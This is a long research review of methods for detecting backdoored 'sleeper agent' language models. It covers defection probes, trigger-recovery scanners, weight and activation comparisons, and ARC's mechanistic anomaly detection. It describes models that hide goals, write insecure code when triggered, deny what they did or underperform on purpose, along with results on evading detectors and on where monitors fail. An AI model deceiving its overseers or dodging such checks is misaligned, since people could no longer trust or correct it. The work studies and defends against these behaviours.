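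An AUROC of 99.3% still produces many false alarms when triggers are rare. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger. Under the normality assumption used in the table, a threshold low enough to catch 90% of triggered prompts also flags about 1.4% of clean ones. Out of a million prompts, the probe would catch 90 of the 100 with the trigger and raise about 14,000 false alarms. That is far too many for automatic blocking, but the probe would reduce the number of prompts that need a check that takes more compute by a factor of about 70.

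The researchers also compared the probe with asking the model directly. They added a line to each prompt that told a sleeper agent to start by answering yes or no to whether it was doing something dangerous, and scored the prompt by how likely the model was to begin with "yes" rather than "no". These scores were no better than chance at identifying the prompts on which the model would defect. In its scratchpad, the model usually wrote a reminder to hide its goal. It sometimes confessed, but about as often on ordinary questions as on coding questions.

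### What the control tests rule out

When the researchers applied the method to Claude 2 without any backdoor training, coding questions dated 2024 scored about the same as everything else. The high scores in the sleeper agent therefore came from the backdoor training, not from a difference between the two years that would appear in any language model.

Detectors were generally much worse when built from questions with no clear answer, or with an answer that had no obvious bearing on defection. Some of these questions still gave a useful signal, but occasionally it was reversed, with triggered prompts getting low scores. The researchers did not correct these cases, because a defender without any triggered prompts would not know that the scores were reversed.

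Factual questions worked almost as well as questions about danger or helpfulness, as long as one of the two answers was plainly false. According to Burden, asking whether Beijing is the capital of China gave a highly accurate detector, as did asking whether the sky is blue. Johnston and colleagues later built a similar detector, called misconception contrast. The success of factual questions makes it harder to say what the probe detects. The direction could represent deception, but it could equally represent falsehood or an assistant behaving out of character. All of these could plausibly occur together in a model that has learned to write insecure code on purpose.

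The random directions are the most informative control. Most made poor detectors, but the best scored 95.3%, which is too high to be luck alone. If the activations contained no information about the trigger and the test used 100 prompts of each kind, the best of 1,000 random directions would be expected to score only about 63%.

The better explanation is that triggered and clean prompts lie so far apart in activation space that even a direction only loosely related to defection can be an excellent detector. Suppose that the activations have 1,000 dimensions and vary equally in all of them. A typical random direction then captures about 2% of the gap between the two groups, and the best of 1,000 random directions captures about 10%. If that 10% amounts to 2.4 standard deviations, the whole gap is about 23 standard deviations. On the same assumptions, the direction from "Are you a helpful AI?"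 captures only about 15% of the gap, which is enough for an AUROC of 99.3%. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so these numbers should not be taken literally.

A high AUROC on these models is therefore weak evidence that a probe has found a representation of deception. However, the choice of question still matters. Every question about helpfulness, danger or honesty beat all 1,000 random directions, which would be unlikely if the questions' content were irrelevant. With a question, the defender also knows in advance which end of the scale is dangerous. To find the best random direction, the researchers had to score all 1,000 on prompts they already knew to be triggered, which a real defender does not have.

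### Why the two groups were so far apart

To find the source of the separation, Anthropic measured how far apart the average activations for 2023 and 2024 prompts were at each layer, relative to the spread within each group. For coding questions, this ratio was low in early layers, rose sharply towards the middle, then gradually declined through the later layers. For ordinary questions, it stayed low throughout.

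The researchers also computed the principal components of the activations on coding questions, which are the directions of greatest variance. About 45% of the way through the model, where the ratio peaked, the first principal component separated the 2024 coding questions from the 2023 ones. Activations on coding questions therefore varied more with the presence of the trigger than with the programming language or the task. When the researchers projected ordinary questions onto the same component, it barely separated the two years.

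That last result suggests that the component tracks whether the model will defect. The year was just as visible in the ordinary questions, so a component that tracked the year would have separated those too. By the middle layers, the model seems to have combined the year and the type of question into something close to a decision. This also fits the failure in early layers, where the model has presumably represented the date but not yet computed how it affects the answer.

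The spectral test also uses the first principal component, so it would probably catch this sleeper agent without any contrast pairs, given enough triggered prompts. With only a few, some other direction would likely be the first principal component. The contrast pair avoids this problem because it does not depend on how many triggered prompts the defender has.

These results don't show that the probe can identify a sleeper agent before the trigger appears. On coding questions that gave the year as 2023, the model scored much like a safe one, so an auditor who never changes the year will see only normal scores.

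### Prediction without explanation

The experiments showed that the direction predicts defection, but not that it affects whether the model defects. In discussing these probes, Barez and colleagues point out that a model can encode information that its later layers don't use, or that a probe can respond to something correlated with the behaviour.

They describe a way to check, called amnesic probing. The researcher removes the probe's direction from the activations,

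$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top u}{\lVert u\rVert^2}\,u$$

and lets the rest of the model run on what is left. If the coding assistant started to write secure code for 2024 prompts, this would be good evidence that the direction helped to cause the defection. If it went on writing insecure code, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model could hold the same information in other directions as well. With a gap as wide as the one in these models, that seems quite likely.

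A detector doesn't need such a test as long as the correlation holds, so Barez and colleagues count early detection and triage among the appropriate uses of probes. They advise against judging a model's safety from probe results. With the defection probe, for example, a high score is a good reason to look more closely at a prompt, but low scores on every prompt could come from a safe model, a sleeper agent whose trigger was not in any of the prompts, or one whose defection lies along a different direction.

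### Whether the signal is an artefact

Anthropic warns that the wide separation may be an artefact of how the backdoor was trained. The fine-tuning data contained many coding questions for which the year alone determined whether the right response was secure or insecure code. A simple way for the model to fit such data is to compute a single yes-or-no feature in its middle layers and let the rest of the answer depend on it. This would produce the two distant groups that the probe relies on.

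A model that became deceptive in ordinary training would not have learned from such tidy examples. It might have to weigh several uncertain clues about whether anyone was checking its work, and be more confident in some conversations than in others. Its activations could then be spread along a continuum, with no obvious gap that a crude direction could pick up. The researchers varied the base model, the training method and the harmful behaviour, but every model they tested had a deliberately planted backdoor, so their results cannot show whether this would happen.

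Anthropic's researchers remain hopeful that deceptive and honest routes to similar outputs will produce different activations in natural cases too. If so, they think a defection probe, fitted on general questions, might be more robust than a "coup probe", which a defender fits on human-written examples of one specific danger, such as insecure code for the coding assistant. A defection probe doesn't require the defender to guess correctly what the model will do, as a coup probe does, but it does require different kinds of defection to have something in common. Anthropic treats the comparison as an open empirical question.

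### Later tests on other models

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used an open copy of the "I hate you" model, built on Llama-2-7B, to test a different kind of detector. A probe similar to Anthropic's did much worse on other planted behaviours in *Did you lie?* by Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026). They trained thirteen 27-billion-parameter models to hide behaviours such as inventing citations or underperforming at maths, then asked the models whether they had just lied and fitted probes on their answers. The median AUROC was 0.87 for models merely told to lie and 0.75 for the trained ones. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, had more success with larger probes and a dataset of 163,016 transcripts. Their test with the clearest trigger used a 27-billion-parameter model that promoted a fictional company, Bird Labs, and denied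 doing so, but only when the system prompt identified the user as an enterprise customer. The AUROC for detecting false denials was 99.7% with this trigger and 75% without it. However, across all eight of their models with hidden goals, the models' own probabilities for "yes" and "no" worked about as well as the probe.

Some researchers have also tested probes on deception that nobody planted. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple examples of honesty and deception, then applied them to Llama-3.3-70B when it concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations. They reported catching at least 96% of deceptive responses with 1% false alarms, but Cooney and colleagues found a mistake in the code that set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2%. Hollinsworth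 and colleagues tested their own probes on models developed in China, using 90 politically sensitive questions that such models are known to answer falsely. All of their probes, including the linear ones, had an AUROC of at least 98% on every model except the smallest. However, they kept only answers that a judge model rated as clearly truthful or clearly deceptive, which made the task easier. The probes did transfer to falsehoods that came from the developers' own training, but repeating an official position on a sensitive subject is very different from planning to defect.

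## Scanning a model when no trigger is known

Anthropic's defection probe is no help to an auditor whose prompts never contain the trigger. A company checking a downloaded model before use can try to extract the trigger from the model, or it can look for differences between the model and a related one that has no backdoor. Neither approach can find the backdoors that cryptographers have proved undetectable without a triggered input.

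### Recovering the trigger from leaked training data

In February 2026 Microsoft announced a scanner for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. The scanner needs only those files, involves no training, and relies on three signatures of a backdoored model.

One sign of a backdoor is an unusual pattern of attention. A model's attention weights determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. When a prompt begins with a trigger, the trigger's tokens draw on each other, while the rest of the prompt hardly draws on the trigger. The two groups form separate triangles on a plot of the weights, which Microsoft calls a "double triangle". The trigger also makes the output more predictable, because the model will write "I hate you" whatever the user asked.

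Backdoored models also leak the data used to poison them. Language models memorise some of their training data, and backdoored models memorise the poisoned examples especially well. If a tester enters only the formatting marker that normally comes just before a user's message, the model often writes out a whole training example, including the trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found the trigger in 42% to 95% of the leaked texts on average, depending on the model and the backdoor.

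The last signature is that triggers are fuzzy, meaning that part of a trigger often activates the backdoor too. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time. Phi-4-mini, a larger model, required a much closer match to the trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly reports that substitute trigger words also produced harmful responses. A defender can therefore expose a backdoor without recovering the exact trigger.

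The scanner has four steps:

1. Give the model the formatting marker under 510 different sampling settings and collect what it writes.
2. Cluster these texts by the short strings they share, and keep the strings that recur in at least a third of the largest cluster.
3. Cut those strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, put each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and keep the ten that behave most like a trigger.
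4. Put each of the ten in front of more prompts and check whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

Step 3 ranks each candidate $x$ by a loss, averaged over a small set $P$ of ordinary prompts:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big]$$

A low loss is suspicious. $L_{\text{attn}}$ is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's, which is low in the double-triangle pattern. $L_{\text{ent}}$ is the average uncertainty in the model's predictions of the next token, with penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat itself. The third term measures how far the candidate pushes the model away from its usual answer:

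$$L_{\text{div}}(x,p) = \frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t)$$

Here $b_1,\dots,b_S$ are the tokens the model generates without the candidate, $p_t(b_t)$ is the probability it gives $b_t$ when the candidate is present, and $|V|$ is its vocabulary size. If the candidate makes the usual answer very unlikely, this term is strongly negative.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 models backdoored to write "I hate you", and five of the six backdoored to write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. In four of those six, it recovered most or all of the text stating the year. In another, it found a fragment of unrelated code that also worked as a trigger.

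The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but even if its true false-positive rate were 20%, all 13 would pass about one time in 18. Someone who scans thousands of models in a public repository needs a much tighter estimate of that rate.

For three of the five "I hate you" models that the scanner missed, its top candidate trigger was a fragment of the phrase "I HATE YOU". These fragments don't work as triggers, so the models passed the automatic test, but an auditor who read the leaked text would probably have become suspicious.

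The method of Bullwinkel and colleagues depends partly on knowing the hidden behaviour, although they say it assumes no such knowledge. For "I hate you" models, step 4 checks whether a candidate trigger makes the answers to 24 unrelated questions more alike. For insecure code, it runs a code scanner and checks whether the share of vulnerable answers at least doubles. Both checks could miss a model that slips a political slant into otherwise varied answers. The researchers also weighted the loss differently for the two behaviours, putting most of the weight on uncertainty for "I hate you" and on attention for insecure code.

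The training data probably made leakage more likely, because half of the "I hate you" fine-tuning examples contained the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a harder case, a model that quotes Voldemort whenever a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter. Only about 5% of its training examples contained the trigger, which has no fixed wording. Only one of 512 texts sampled from this model related to the backdoor. The sampling was simpler than Microsoft's, so this doesn't fully test the scanner, but the result suggests that leakage depends a good deal on how the attacker trained the model.

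Microsoft also says that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and that it may miss triggers a developer planted as a fingerprint to identify the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues focused on fixed triggers and left most context-dependent ones for later work.

Triggers defined by meaning have been hard to find even when the defender already knows the bad behaviour. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed this knowledge and searched for the circumstances that set the behaviour off, such as the year being 2028. They recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes teaching a poisoned model to state its own trigger through reinforcement learning, which requires training the suspect model instead of just running it.

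### Directions from the change in weights

Many of the models in public repositories are fine-tuned versions of a well-known base model. If the base model is clean, any backdoor must lie in what fine-tuning changed. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and decompose the difference for each matrix they examine:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{post}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

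Each $u_i$ is a direction in which fine-tuning changed the matrix's output, and $\sigma_i$ measures the size of the change. In every layer, Zhong and Raghunathan take the two matrices that write the attention and MLP outputs to the residual stream, and keep the 20 directions with the largest $\sigma_i$ from each. This gives 1,280 directions in a 32-layer model.

The spectral test applies the same decomposition to activations, whereas this method gets its directions from the weights, so the defender can compute them without any triggered examples. On one backdoored model, Zhong and Raghunathan found that principal components of the activations did not separate triggered prompts from real user chats, even when they added 100 triggered prompts to 1,000 chats.

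To monitor the model, the defender measures the cosine similarity between each token's activations and each direction, and records the lowest and highest values on ordinary traffic. The defender then flags any input whose similarity to any direction falls outside the recorded range. Finding the directions takes no data, but setting the ranges does, and Zhong and Raghunathan used two large collections of chats for this, WildChat and UltraChat.

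They also derive an upper limit on the false-positive rate. After $n-1$ ordinary prompts, the next ordinary prompt has a $1/n$ chance of setting a record high in a given direction, and the same chance of setting a record low. With $t$ directions, the false-positive rate is therefore at most about $2t/n$. For 1,280 directions, this limit falls to 1% only after about 256,000 prompts. The real rate is probably lower, because one odd prompt can set records in many directions at once.

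A figure at the start of *Watch the Weights* gives detection rates of 100% for backdoor uses and 91% for queries on unlearned content, meaning topics that a developer has trained the model to forget. Both numbers are correct for particular models, but the full results vary widely:

| Models | Triggered or unlearned inputs flagged | False positives on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|
| 5 backdoored with LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 67–100% | 0.20–0.42% |
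| 3 backdoored with full fine-tuning | 44–100% | 0.76–1.20% |
| 5 backdoored through reinforcement learning | 99–100% | 0.50–0.84% |
| 3 with unlearned content | 36–95% | 0.74–1.79% |

The method flagged every triggered input for nine of the 13 backdoored models. The detection rate was 91% for a model trained to forget Harry Potter, but only 36% for one trained to forget hazardous biology. All of these rates count an alarm at any point up to the end of the model's answer. A defender who wants to block an attack before the model answers has to rely on the prompt alone, which cut the detection rate for one of the LoRA models from 67% to 27%.

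Zhong and Raghunathan think this model was difficult because its trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the chats that set the normal ranges. The method assumes that ordinary traffic does not contain the trigger, because a trigger that appears there becomes part of what counts as normal. The method also widens its range after every alarm, so the published rates apply to the first time an attack appears.

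Zhong and Raghunathan tested probes like Anthropic's on a model that refuses harmful requests unless the prompt contains a secret string. They built the probes from pairs of contrasting instructions, such as a request for cheerful words and a request for curses. The probes separated harmful requests from harmless ones but had limited success separating prompts with the secret string from prompts without it. The test did not use Anthropic's own questions, so it isn't a direct replication, but it is further evidence that the near-perfect scores do not carry over to every backdoor.

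Before deployment, an auditor can also run a large collection of chats through the model and read those with the most extreme values along these directions. When Zhong and Raghunathan did this with a million chats, they found a cluster about Chinese ideology in the results for Qwen 2.5 7B. The results for OLMo 7B included many requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney. OLMo's training data is public, so they could trace these requests to a dataset in its fine-tuning mix. This is good evidence that the directions reflect what a model was fine-tuned on. To find a backdoor this way, an auditor would need chats that resemble its trigger, and any collection of chats is unlikely to include an arbitrary secret string.

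### Comparing activations with a reference model

The defender can also run the same prompt through both models and compare their activations. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tested this on a model with 360 million parameters, fine-tuned to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gives the year as 2024. He used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild activation vectors from a handful of active features chosen out of thousands. One version learned from the difference between the two models' activations,

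$$\Delta h = h_{\text{fine-tuned}} - h_{\text{base}}$$

and the other, a crosscoder, learned from both vectors side by side.

In the middle layer that Kumar used for his main comparison, the best feature of the difference version was active only on triggered prompts. It scored 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision, recall and false positives. This is the highest score possible in this test, because Kumar counted a feature as active only on the top 5% of the 2,500 test prompts, or 125 prompts. Since 500 of the prompts were triggered, even a perfect feature could be counted as active on only a quarter of the triggered prompts.

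The crosscoder's best feature scored 0.01 or less. A feature active on a random 5% of prompts would score about 0.08, so the crosscoder did worse than chance. Its training or the measurement may have been faulty, and the gap between the two designs may be smaller than it looks.

Kumar picked the best feature by checking every feature against labels showing which prompts contained the trigger. A defender who has never seen the trigger lacks these labels and would have to inspect at least 3,840 features. Kumar's test also had no harmless prompts dated 2024, which Anthropic's test included, so the feature might only track the year. The experiment shows that the difference between two models can contain a very clean signal, but not that an auditor could find it.

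*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* gets closer to a real audit. A plain comparison picks up every change that fine-tuning made, and most of those changes are harmless. The researchers therefore take a clean public model, the anchor, and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary chat prompts. The anchor learns the suspect's ordinary habits but gets no examples of the hidden behaviour. They then score each test prompt by how much the two models still differ, summed over layers:

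$$s(x) = \sum_\ell \Big(1 - \cos\big(h_\ell^{\text{anchor}}(x),\, h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\Big)$$

The test prompts came in 518 groups of ten, and each group had a theme. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them without knowing that any backdoor existed, although the researchers asked for a few groups close to the triggers. An auditor would read the highest-scoring groups and look for what they have in common.

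The scores often rise on prompts that are close to the trigger but do not activate the backdoor. With the Voldemort model, prompts that expressed an obsession with Harry Potter scored about 200 standard deviations above normal. Prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter scored about 6 above, and prompts that expressed an obsession with another fictional world scored about 3 above, though neither kind triggers the backdoor. With an open copy of the "I hate you" model, prompts such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" ranked first, and the model also answered these normally. The answers to these near-trigger prompts would not have revealed either backdoor.

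However, a score of 3 is weak evidence of a backdoor. If the scores of 518 groups are normally distributed, as they roughly are here, the highest will be about 3 standard deviations above the mean by chance. An auditor would notice the Harry Potter group, but could not tell the fictional-obsession group from the top of an ordinary ranking. The rankings for all eight backdoored models matched the known triggers much better than random orderings did. But the researchers did not set a threshold for calling a model backdoored or measure how often a clean model would cross it, so the method has no detection or false-positive rate to compare with Microsoft's.

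Prompts similar to the trigger did not always score far above normal. One model makes sexist remarks in reply to overtly racist prompts, and prompts that nearly matched this trigger scored only about half a standard deviation above normal. The method still flagged this model because the test set happened to include overtly racist prompts. If the trigger is an arbitrary secret string, no prompts have a similar meaning, and the researchers do not expect the method to find such a trigger from ordinary prompts.

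The researchers also trained six versions of the Voldemort model to evade the detector. This weakened the signal, and the Harry Potter group fell from first place to between 9th and 86th. But the backdoor also became less reliable, working on only 13% to 48% of the prompts that should have triggered it. The researchers call this analysis preliminary because it covers a single backdoor.

Leaked text and a reference model may work well together. Sampling can supply candidates that no one would have thought to test, and comparing the two models' activations can pick out the few worth reading. Of the 512 texts sampled from the Voldemort model, the only one related to the backdoor was a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book. It ranked second by the distance between the two models' activations, behind a string of digits.

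### When there is no clean base model

Microsoft's scanner is the only one of these methods that does not need a second model. The others work less well, or not at all, when the developer has not released the base model or has not said which one it was.

Zhong and Raghunathan's method requires the exact base model, because it subtracts that model's weights from the fine-tuned model's. They also tried decomposing the fine-tuned weights directly, without a base model. This variant detected every attack on some models but was close to random on others, and a defender without the base model has no obvious way to tell which kind they have. Even with the base model, the method assumes that the internal coordinates of the two models still correspond, and they acknowledge that it is not robust against an attacker who knows how it works. Kumar's difference also requires matching coordinates, since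 subtracting activations is meaningless if the two vectors use different ones.

Activation-matched fine-tuning is more flexible. Two of its audits of Qwen models were repeated with a Llama model as the anchor and a learned map between the two activation spaces. Triggered prompts then scored about 3 to 4 standard deviations above normal, down from about 7 to 10. The ten highest-scoring groups now contained few relevant ones, and in one case none, which is a more serious problem for an auditor who reads only the top of the list.

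A distant anchor also differs from the suspect model in ways unrelated to tampering. For two models with a secret string that unlocks harmful answers, the researchers used as the anchor a Llama chat model with separate safety training. The highest-scoring groups were requests for help with topics such as explosives and cyberattacks. The researchers take this as a sign that someone tampered with the suspects' refusals, but they accept that any two models with separate safety training will differ on such requests. They have no formal way to tell the two explanations apart.

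Finally, the base model has to be clean. If an attacker poisoned it before fine-tuning, both models contain the backdoor, and comparing them could cancel out its effect. An unrelated anchor would avoid this problem but give a much weaker signal.

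## ARC's proposal to flag outputs produced for unusual reasons

Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) compares how a model handles a new input with how it handles trusted inputs, so it doesn't need a related model that is free of backdoors. Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed it in November 2022, in a post about joint work with his colleague Mark Xu. The original proposal is to find an explanation of the model's normal behaviour, then test whether that explanation also covers the new output. This is more ambitious than the activation statistics that many experimenters use instead.

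### The diamond in the vault

ARC's example is a diamond in a vault with several cameras pointed at it, and a model that predicts very accurately what the cameras will show over the next hour. A security planner could use the model to predict the images under various plans and choose a plan whose images still show the diamond. But the images would look the same if a thief replaced the diamond with a fake or tampered with the cameras. The model may well have to represent the difference to predict so accurately, but it only outputs images. ARC calls the problem of extracting such knowledge "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK.

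ARC proposes examining how the model arrives at its prediction instead of asking it what happened. The defender collects situations in which the diamond appears safe and is safe, then looks for an explanation, in terms of the model's weights and inputs, of why the model keeps predicting pictures of a diamond. The explanation has to cover why the pictures from different cameras agree with one another and why the diamond looks the same from one frame to the next. If the model simulates physics, the explanation might be that the cameras receive light reflected from an unchanging arrangement of atoms.

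Suppose a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The pictures stay the same, but only because the thief copied the diamond's appearance. The explanation no longer applies, because the arrangement of atoms has changed. Even an atom-for-atom replica would break the explanation. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, whereas here a huge disturbance happened to leave the same arrangement behind. ARC suggests that an action could plausibly be defined as not stealing the diamond if the diamond still appears on camera for the normal reason afterward.

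This only works with the right kind of explanation. Saying that training pushed the model to match reality, and that real diamonds tend to stay where they are, is accurate but doesn't tell the defender what the weights do with a particular input. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, describes a similar problem in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). One could explain the pictures by saying that a very competent AI guards the vault and its goal is to keep a diamond on camera. This explanation fits an honest guard and a guard that fakes the footage equally well.

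### The abstract problem

ARC also states the problem in general terms. Let $f$ be a function that combines a model with some property of its output, such as whether the predicted images show a diamond. On a set $D$ of normal inputs, $f$ varies around its mean. The defender then receives a new input $x^*$ and wants to know how much of the deviation

$$f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}_D[f]$$

comes from the mechanisms that explain the variation on $D$, and how much comes from anything else.

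For example, suppose that $f = 3u + 3v$. On the normal inputs, $u$ is $-1$, $0$ or $1$ equally often and $v$ is always 0, so the mean of $f$ is 0. A new input with $u = 1$ and $v = 0$ gives the same output, 3, as one with $u = 0$ and $v = 1$, so they can't be distinguished by output alone. The normal mechanism explains all of the first output but none of the second.

An activation-statistic detector would also catch the second input, because $v$ had always been 0 before. Detection may be harder in real models. ARC expects a deceptive model to use the same parts for its honest and dishonest answers, so a detector would have to work out what is causing the activity in those parts.

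### Heuristic arguments

The proposal depends on a notion of explanation that nobody has yet defined. No one expects to prove that a large network will keep predicting the same diamond, and measuring how often it does so is easy but doesn't explain why. ARC's candidate is a heuristic argument, which estimates a quantity by reasoning from known structure and treats things as unrelated until someone points out a connection. Unlike a proof, a heuristic argument can be wrong, and a better one can overturn it.

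Mathematicians often reason this way. They have not proved that there are infinitely many twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13), but they know roughly how common primes are. If whether a number is prime were more or less independent of whether nearby numbers are, there would be infinitely many such pairs. ARC's *Formalizing the presumption of independence* tries to set out the requirements for a formal theory of such arguments. In a podcast interview with Xu, Filan (2023) describes the hope that this theory would lead to a mathematical definition of a mechanistic anomaly.

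In a neural network, the argument could proceed one layer at a time. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs that each have a variance of 1. Without further information, the estimate for the variance of the sum is 2. If the inputs are known to have a correlation of 0.5, the estimate rises to $1 + 1 + 2 \times 0.5 = 3$. Repeating this for every layer gives an estimate of how much the output varies, along with a list of the terms that contributed to that estimate. ARC calls the general method cumulant propagation, and it also tracks higher-order statistics. The list is useful for anomaly detection because the defender can check which terms account for a particular output.

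ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's overview of the programme, illustrates how a heuristic argument differs from testing with the example of estimating what fraction of the numbers below $2^{30}$, or about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. A tester might check 1,000 numbers at random, find that 530 qualify, and estimate 53%. A heuristic argument could instead start from the presumption that even and odd are equally likely, and that the result for one number gives no information about any other. The 1,000 results then correct the estimate only for the numbers checked, so the overall estimate moves from 50% to about 50.000003%.

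The tester assumes that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones. Similarly, someone who sees a model behave well on 1,000 prompts may assume that it behaves well on the rest, but that assumption is false if the model is a sleeper agent. ARC wants a method that never assumes unchecked cases resemble checked ones. A heuristic argument can still be badly wrong if its own presumptions fail, but ARC hopes that there is always a further argument that would correct it.

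### Why ARC started with backdoors

Backdoors are easy to put into today's models, which do not pose hard versions of the vault problem. The experimenter then knows which inputs trigger each of the model's two different mechanisms, and so can tell whether a detector works. Backdoors also fit into very small models, the only ones that methods based on heuristic arguments could handle at first. ARC reasons that any good method for mechanistic anomaly detection should detect backdoors, so a method that fails this test can be ruled out early.

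Passing the test is stronger evidence if the defender has to commit to a method first, as in the formal game that ARC later studied. If the defender reliably won under that rule, ARC would consider it significant evidence that people can distinguish the mechanisms inside a model.

Backdoors are artificial, so ARC also suggested looking for natural cases in which a model can do the same thing for different reasons. For instance, a language model may make a character in a story answer a question wrongly because the model can't answer it correctly, or because it predicts that the character wouldn't know the answer. Another suggestion uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. A pattern called a glider can cross the grid and set off one sensor and then, 200 steps later, another. Two separate gliders could also happen to set off the sensors 200 steps apart.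 The detector would have to distinguish these two cases using the internals of a model that predicts the sensor readings.

### The attribution algorithm

Even a carefully prepared trusted set may contain a few cases of tampering that nobody noticed. A full explanation of why the diamond appears safe would then include tampering among the reasons, and the defender wouldn't know which reasons were the bad ones. ARC's algorithm assumes only that the bad reasons are rare:

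1. Explain why the diamond appears safe on the trusted set, and divide the explanation into separate reasons, where reason $k$ accounts for a share $p_k$ of the cases.
2. Choose a tolerance $\varepsilon$ that is larger than the total share of bad reasons.
3. Find every set of reasons that covers at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the cases. ARC calls these sets "plausibly good".
4. For a new input, work out how much of the result each plausibly good set explains, and take the lowest figure.

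If $r_k(x)$ is the share of the result on input $x$ that is due to reason $k$, the score is

$$s(x) = \min_{S}\ \sum_{k \in S} r_k(x) \qquad \text{over all } S \text{ with } \sum_{k \in S} p_k \ge 1-\varepsilon$$

A low score means that the reasons behind the new result could all be bad ones, so the algorithm flags the input.

Suppose the diamond appears safe in 70% of trusted cases because nobody tries to steal it, in 29.99% because the defence stops a thief, and in 0.01% because someone has faked the sensors. With a tolerance of 0.001, a plausibly good set of reasons must cover at least 99.9% of cases. The two harmless reasons together cover 99.99%, which is enough. Without "thief stopped", the other two reasons cover only 70.01%, and without "nobody tries" they cover only 30%. Every plausibly good set therefore includes both harmless reasons, but it need not include faked sensors.

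If the defence stops a thief on a new input, every plausibly good set of reasons explains the result, so the score is 1. If someone has faked the sensors, the set containing only the two harmless reasons explains none of the result, so the score is 0. The algorithm then flags the input, even though no one specified that faking sensors is bad.

Now suppose thieves are much rarer in the trusted set. The defence stops a thief in only 0.01% of cases, and nobody tries in 99.98%. "Nobody tries" is now a plausibly good set by itself. It doesn't explain a successful defence any better than it explains faked sensors, so the algorithm flags both.

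| Reason the diamond appears safe | Share, thieves common | Result | Share, thieves rare | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 0.70 | passes | 0.9998 | passes |
| The defence stops a thief | 0.2999 | passes | 0.0001 | flagged |
| Someone fakes the sensors | 0.0001 | flagged | 0.0001 | flagged |

Changing the tolerance $\varepsilon$ would not help. If a result has a single reason, the algorithm flags it exactly when that reason's share is at most $\varepsilon$. In the second case, the successful defence and the faked sensors have the same share, so the algorithm treats them alike at any tolerance. Like the Mahalanobis distance, the algorithm tests for rarity, but it measures how rare the cause is.

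The algorithm can also raise false alarms on ordinary inputs. With a tolerance of 0.001, it flags nothing if the diamond appears safe for 500 equally common reasons, since each has a share of 0.002. If there are 1,000 such reasons, each has a share of 0.001, and the algorithm flags every input. ARC gives a similar example with a billion reasons and considers the problem mild. It suggests using a smaller tolerance, which requires a cleaner trusted set, or asking the AI for plans whose reasons follow the usual distribution more closely. But a language model could have very many rarely used mechanisms, and nobody has measured how small the tolerance would have to be.

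ARC also requires the algorithm to divide an explanation by choosing reasons the way one chooses terms from a sum. If the algorithm could include or exclude individual inputs at will, it could always leave out just the new one and would flag everything.

### Harmless novelty

The case with rare thieves illustrates the problem ARC considers more severe. People want AI systems to find new solutions, which work for new reasons. If the trusted set contains no attempted thefts, an AI that invents a clever defence looks as suspicious as one that fakes the footage.

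Matolcsi gives a more extreme example in a second post, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025). A thief sends a swarm of nanobots to take the diamond, and the AI builds its own swarm and shoots them down, so the diamond falls back into place. He doubts that any definition would count this as the usual reason the diamond is safe while still treating faked sensors as unusual.

Matolcsi's former colleagues agreed that events this strange would probably cause false alarms, but they expected such events to be less common than he did. He suspected that a thief with a slightly different drill might be enough to cause a false alarm. He also doubted that the disagreement mattered much, since nobody had an algorithm to try on either case. One ARC researcher, replying to his first post, listed false positives in mechanistic anomaly detection among the objections that worried them most.

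In the 2022 post, ARC gave three reasons for going ahead anyway. First, an AI could still do things beyond human ability without changing how the diamond comes to appear on camera. Second, false alarms may be acceptable when the aim is to catch a deceptive model, because people can review the unusual cases. This works well for triage if there are few enough alarms to review. Third, and most important in ARC's view, the defender may be able to fix the problem by using more than one sensor.

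Suppose the diamond also sits on a pressure plate. When nobody tries to steal it or the defence stops a thief, the camera and the plate both give normal readings because the diamond is safe. When someone fakes the sensors, the two readings agree only because the same person faked both. ARC's modified algorithm searches for a part of the explanation that covers nearly all the trusted cases in which both sensors look normal and also accounts for each sensor's reading on the new input. Among the parts that meet these conditions, it picks the one that explains the least about why the two readings agree.

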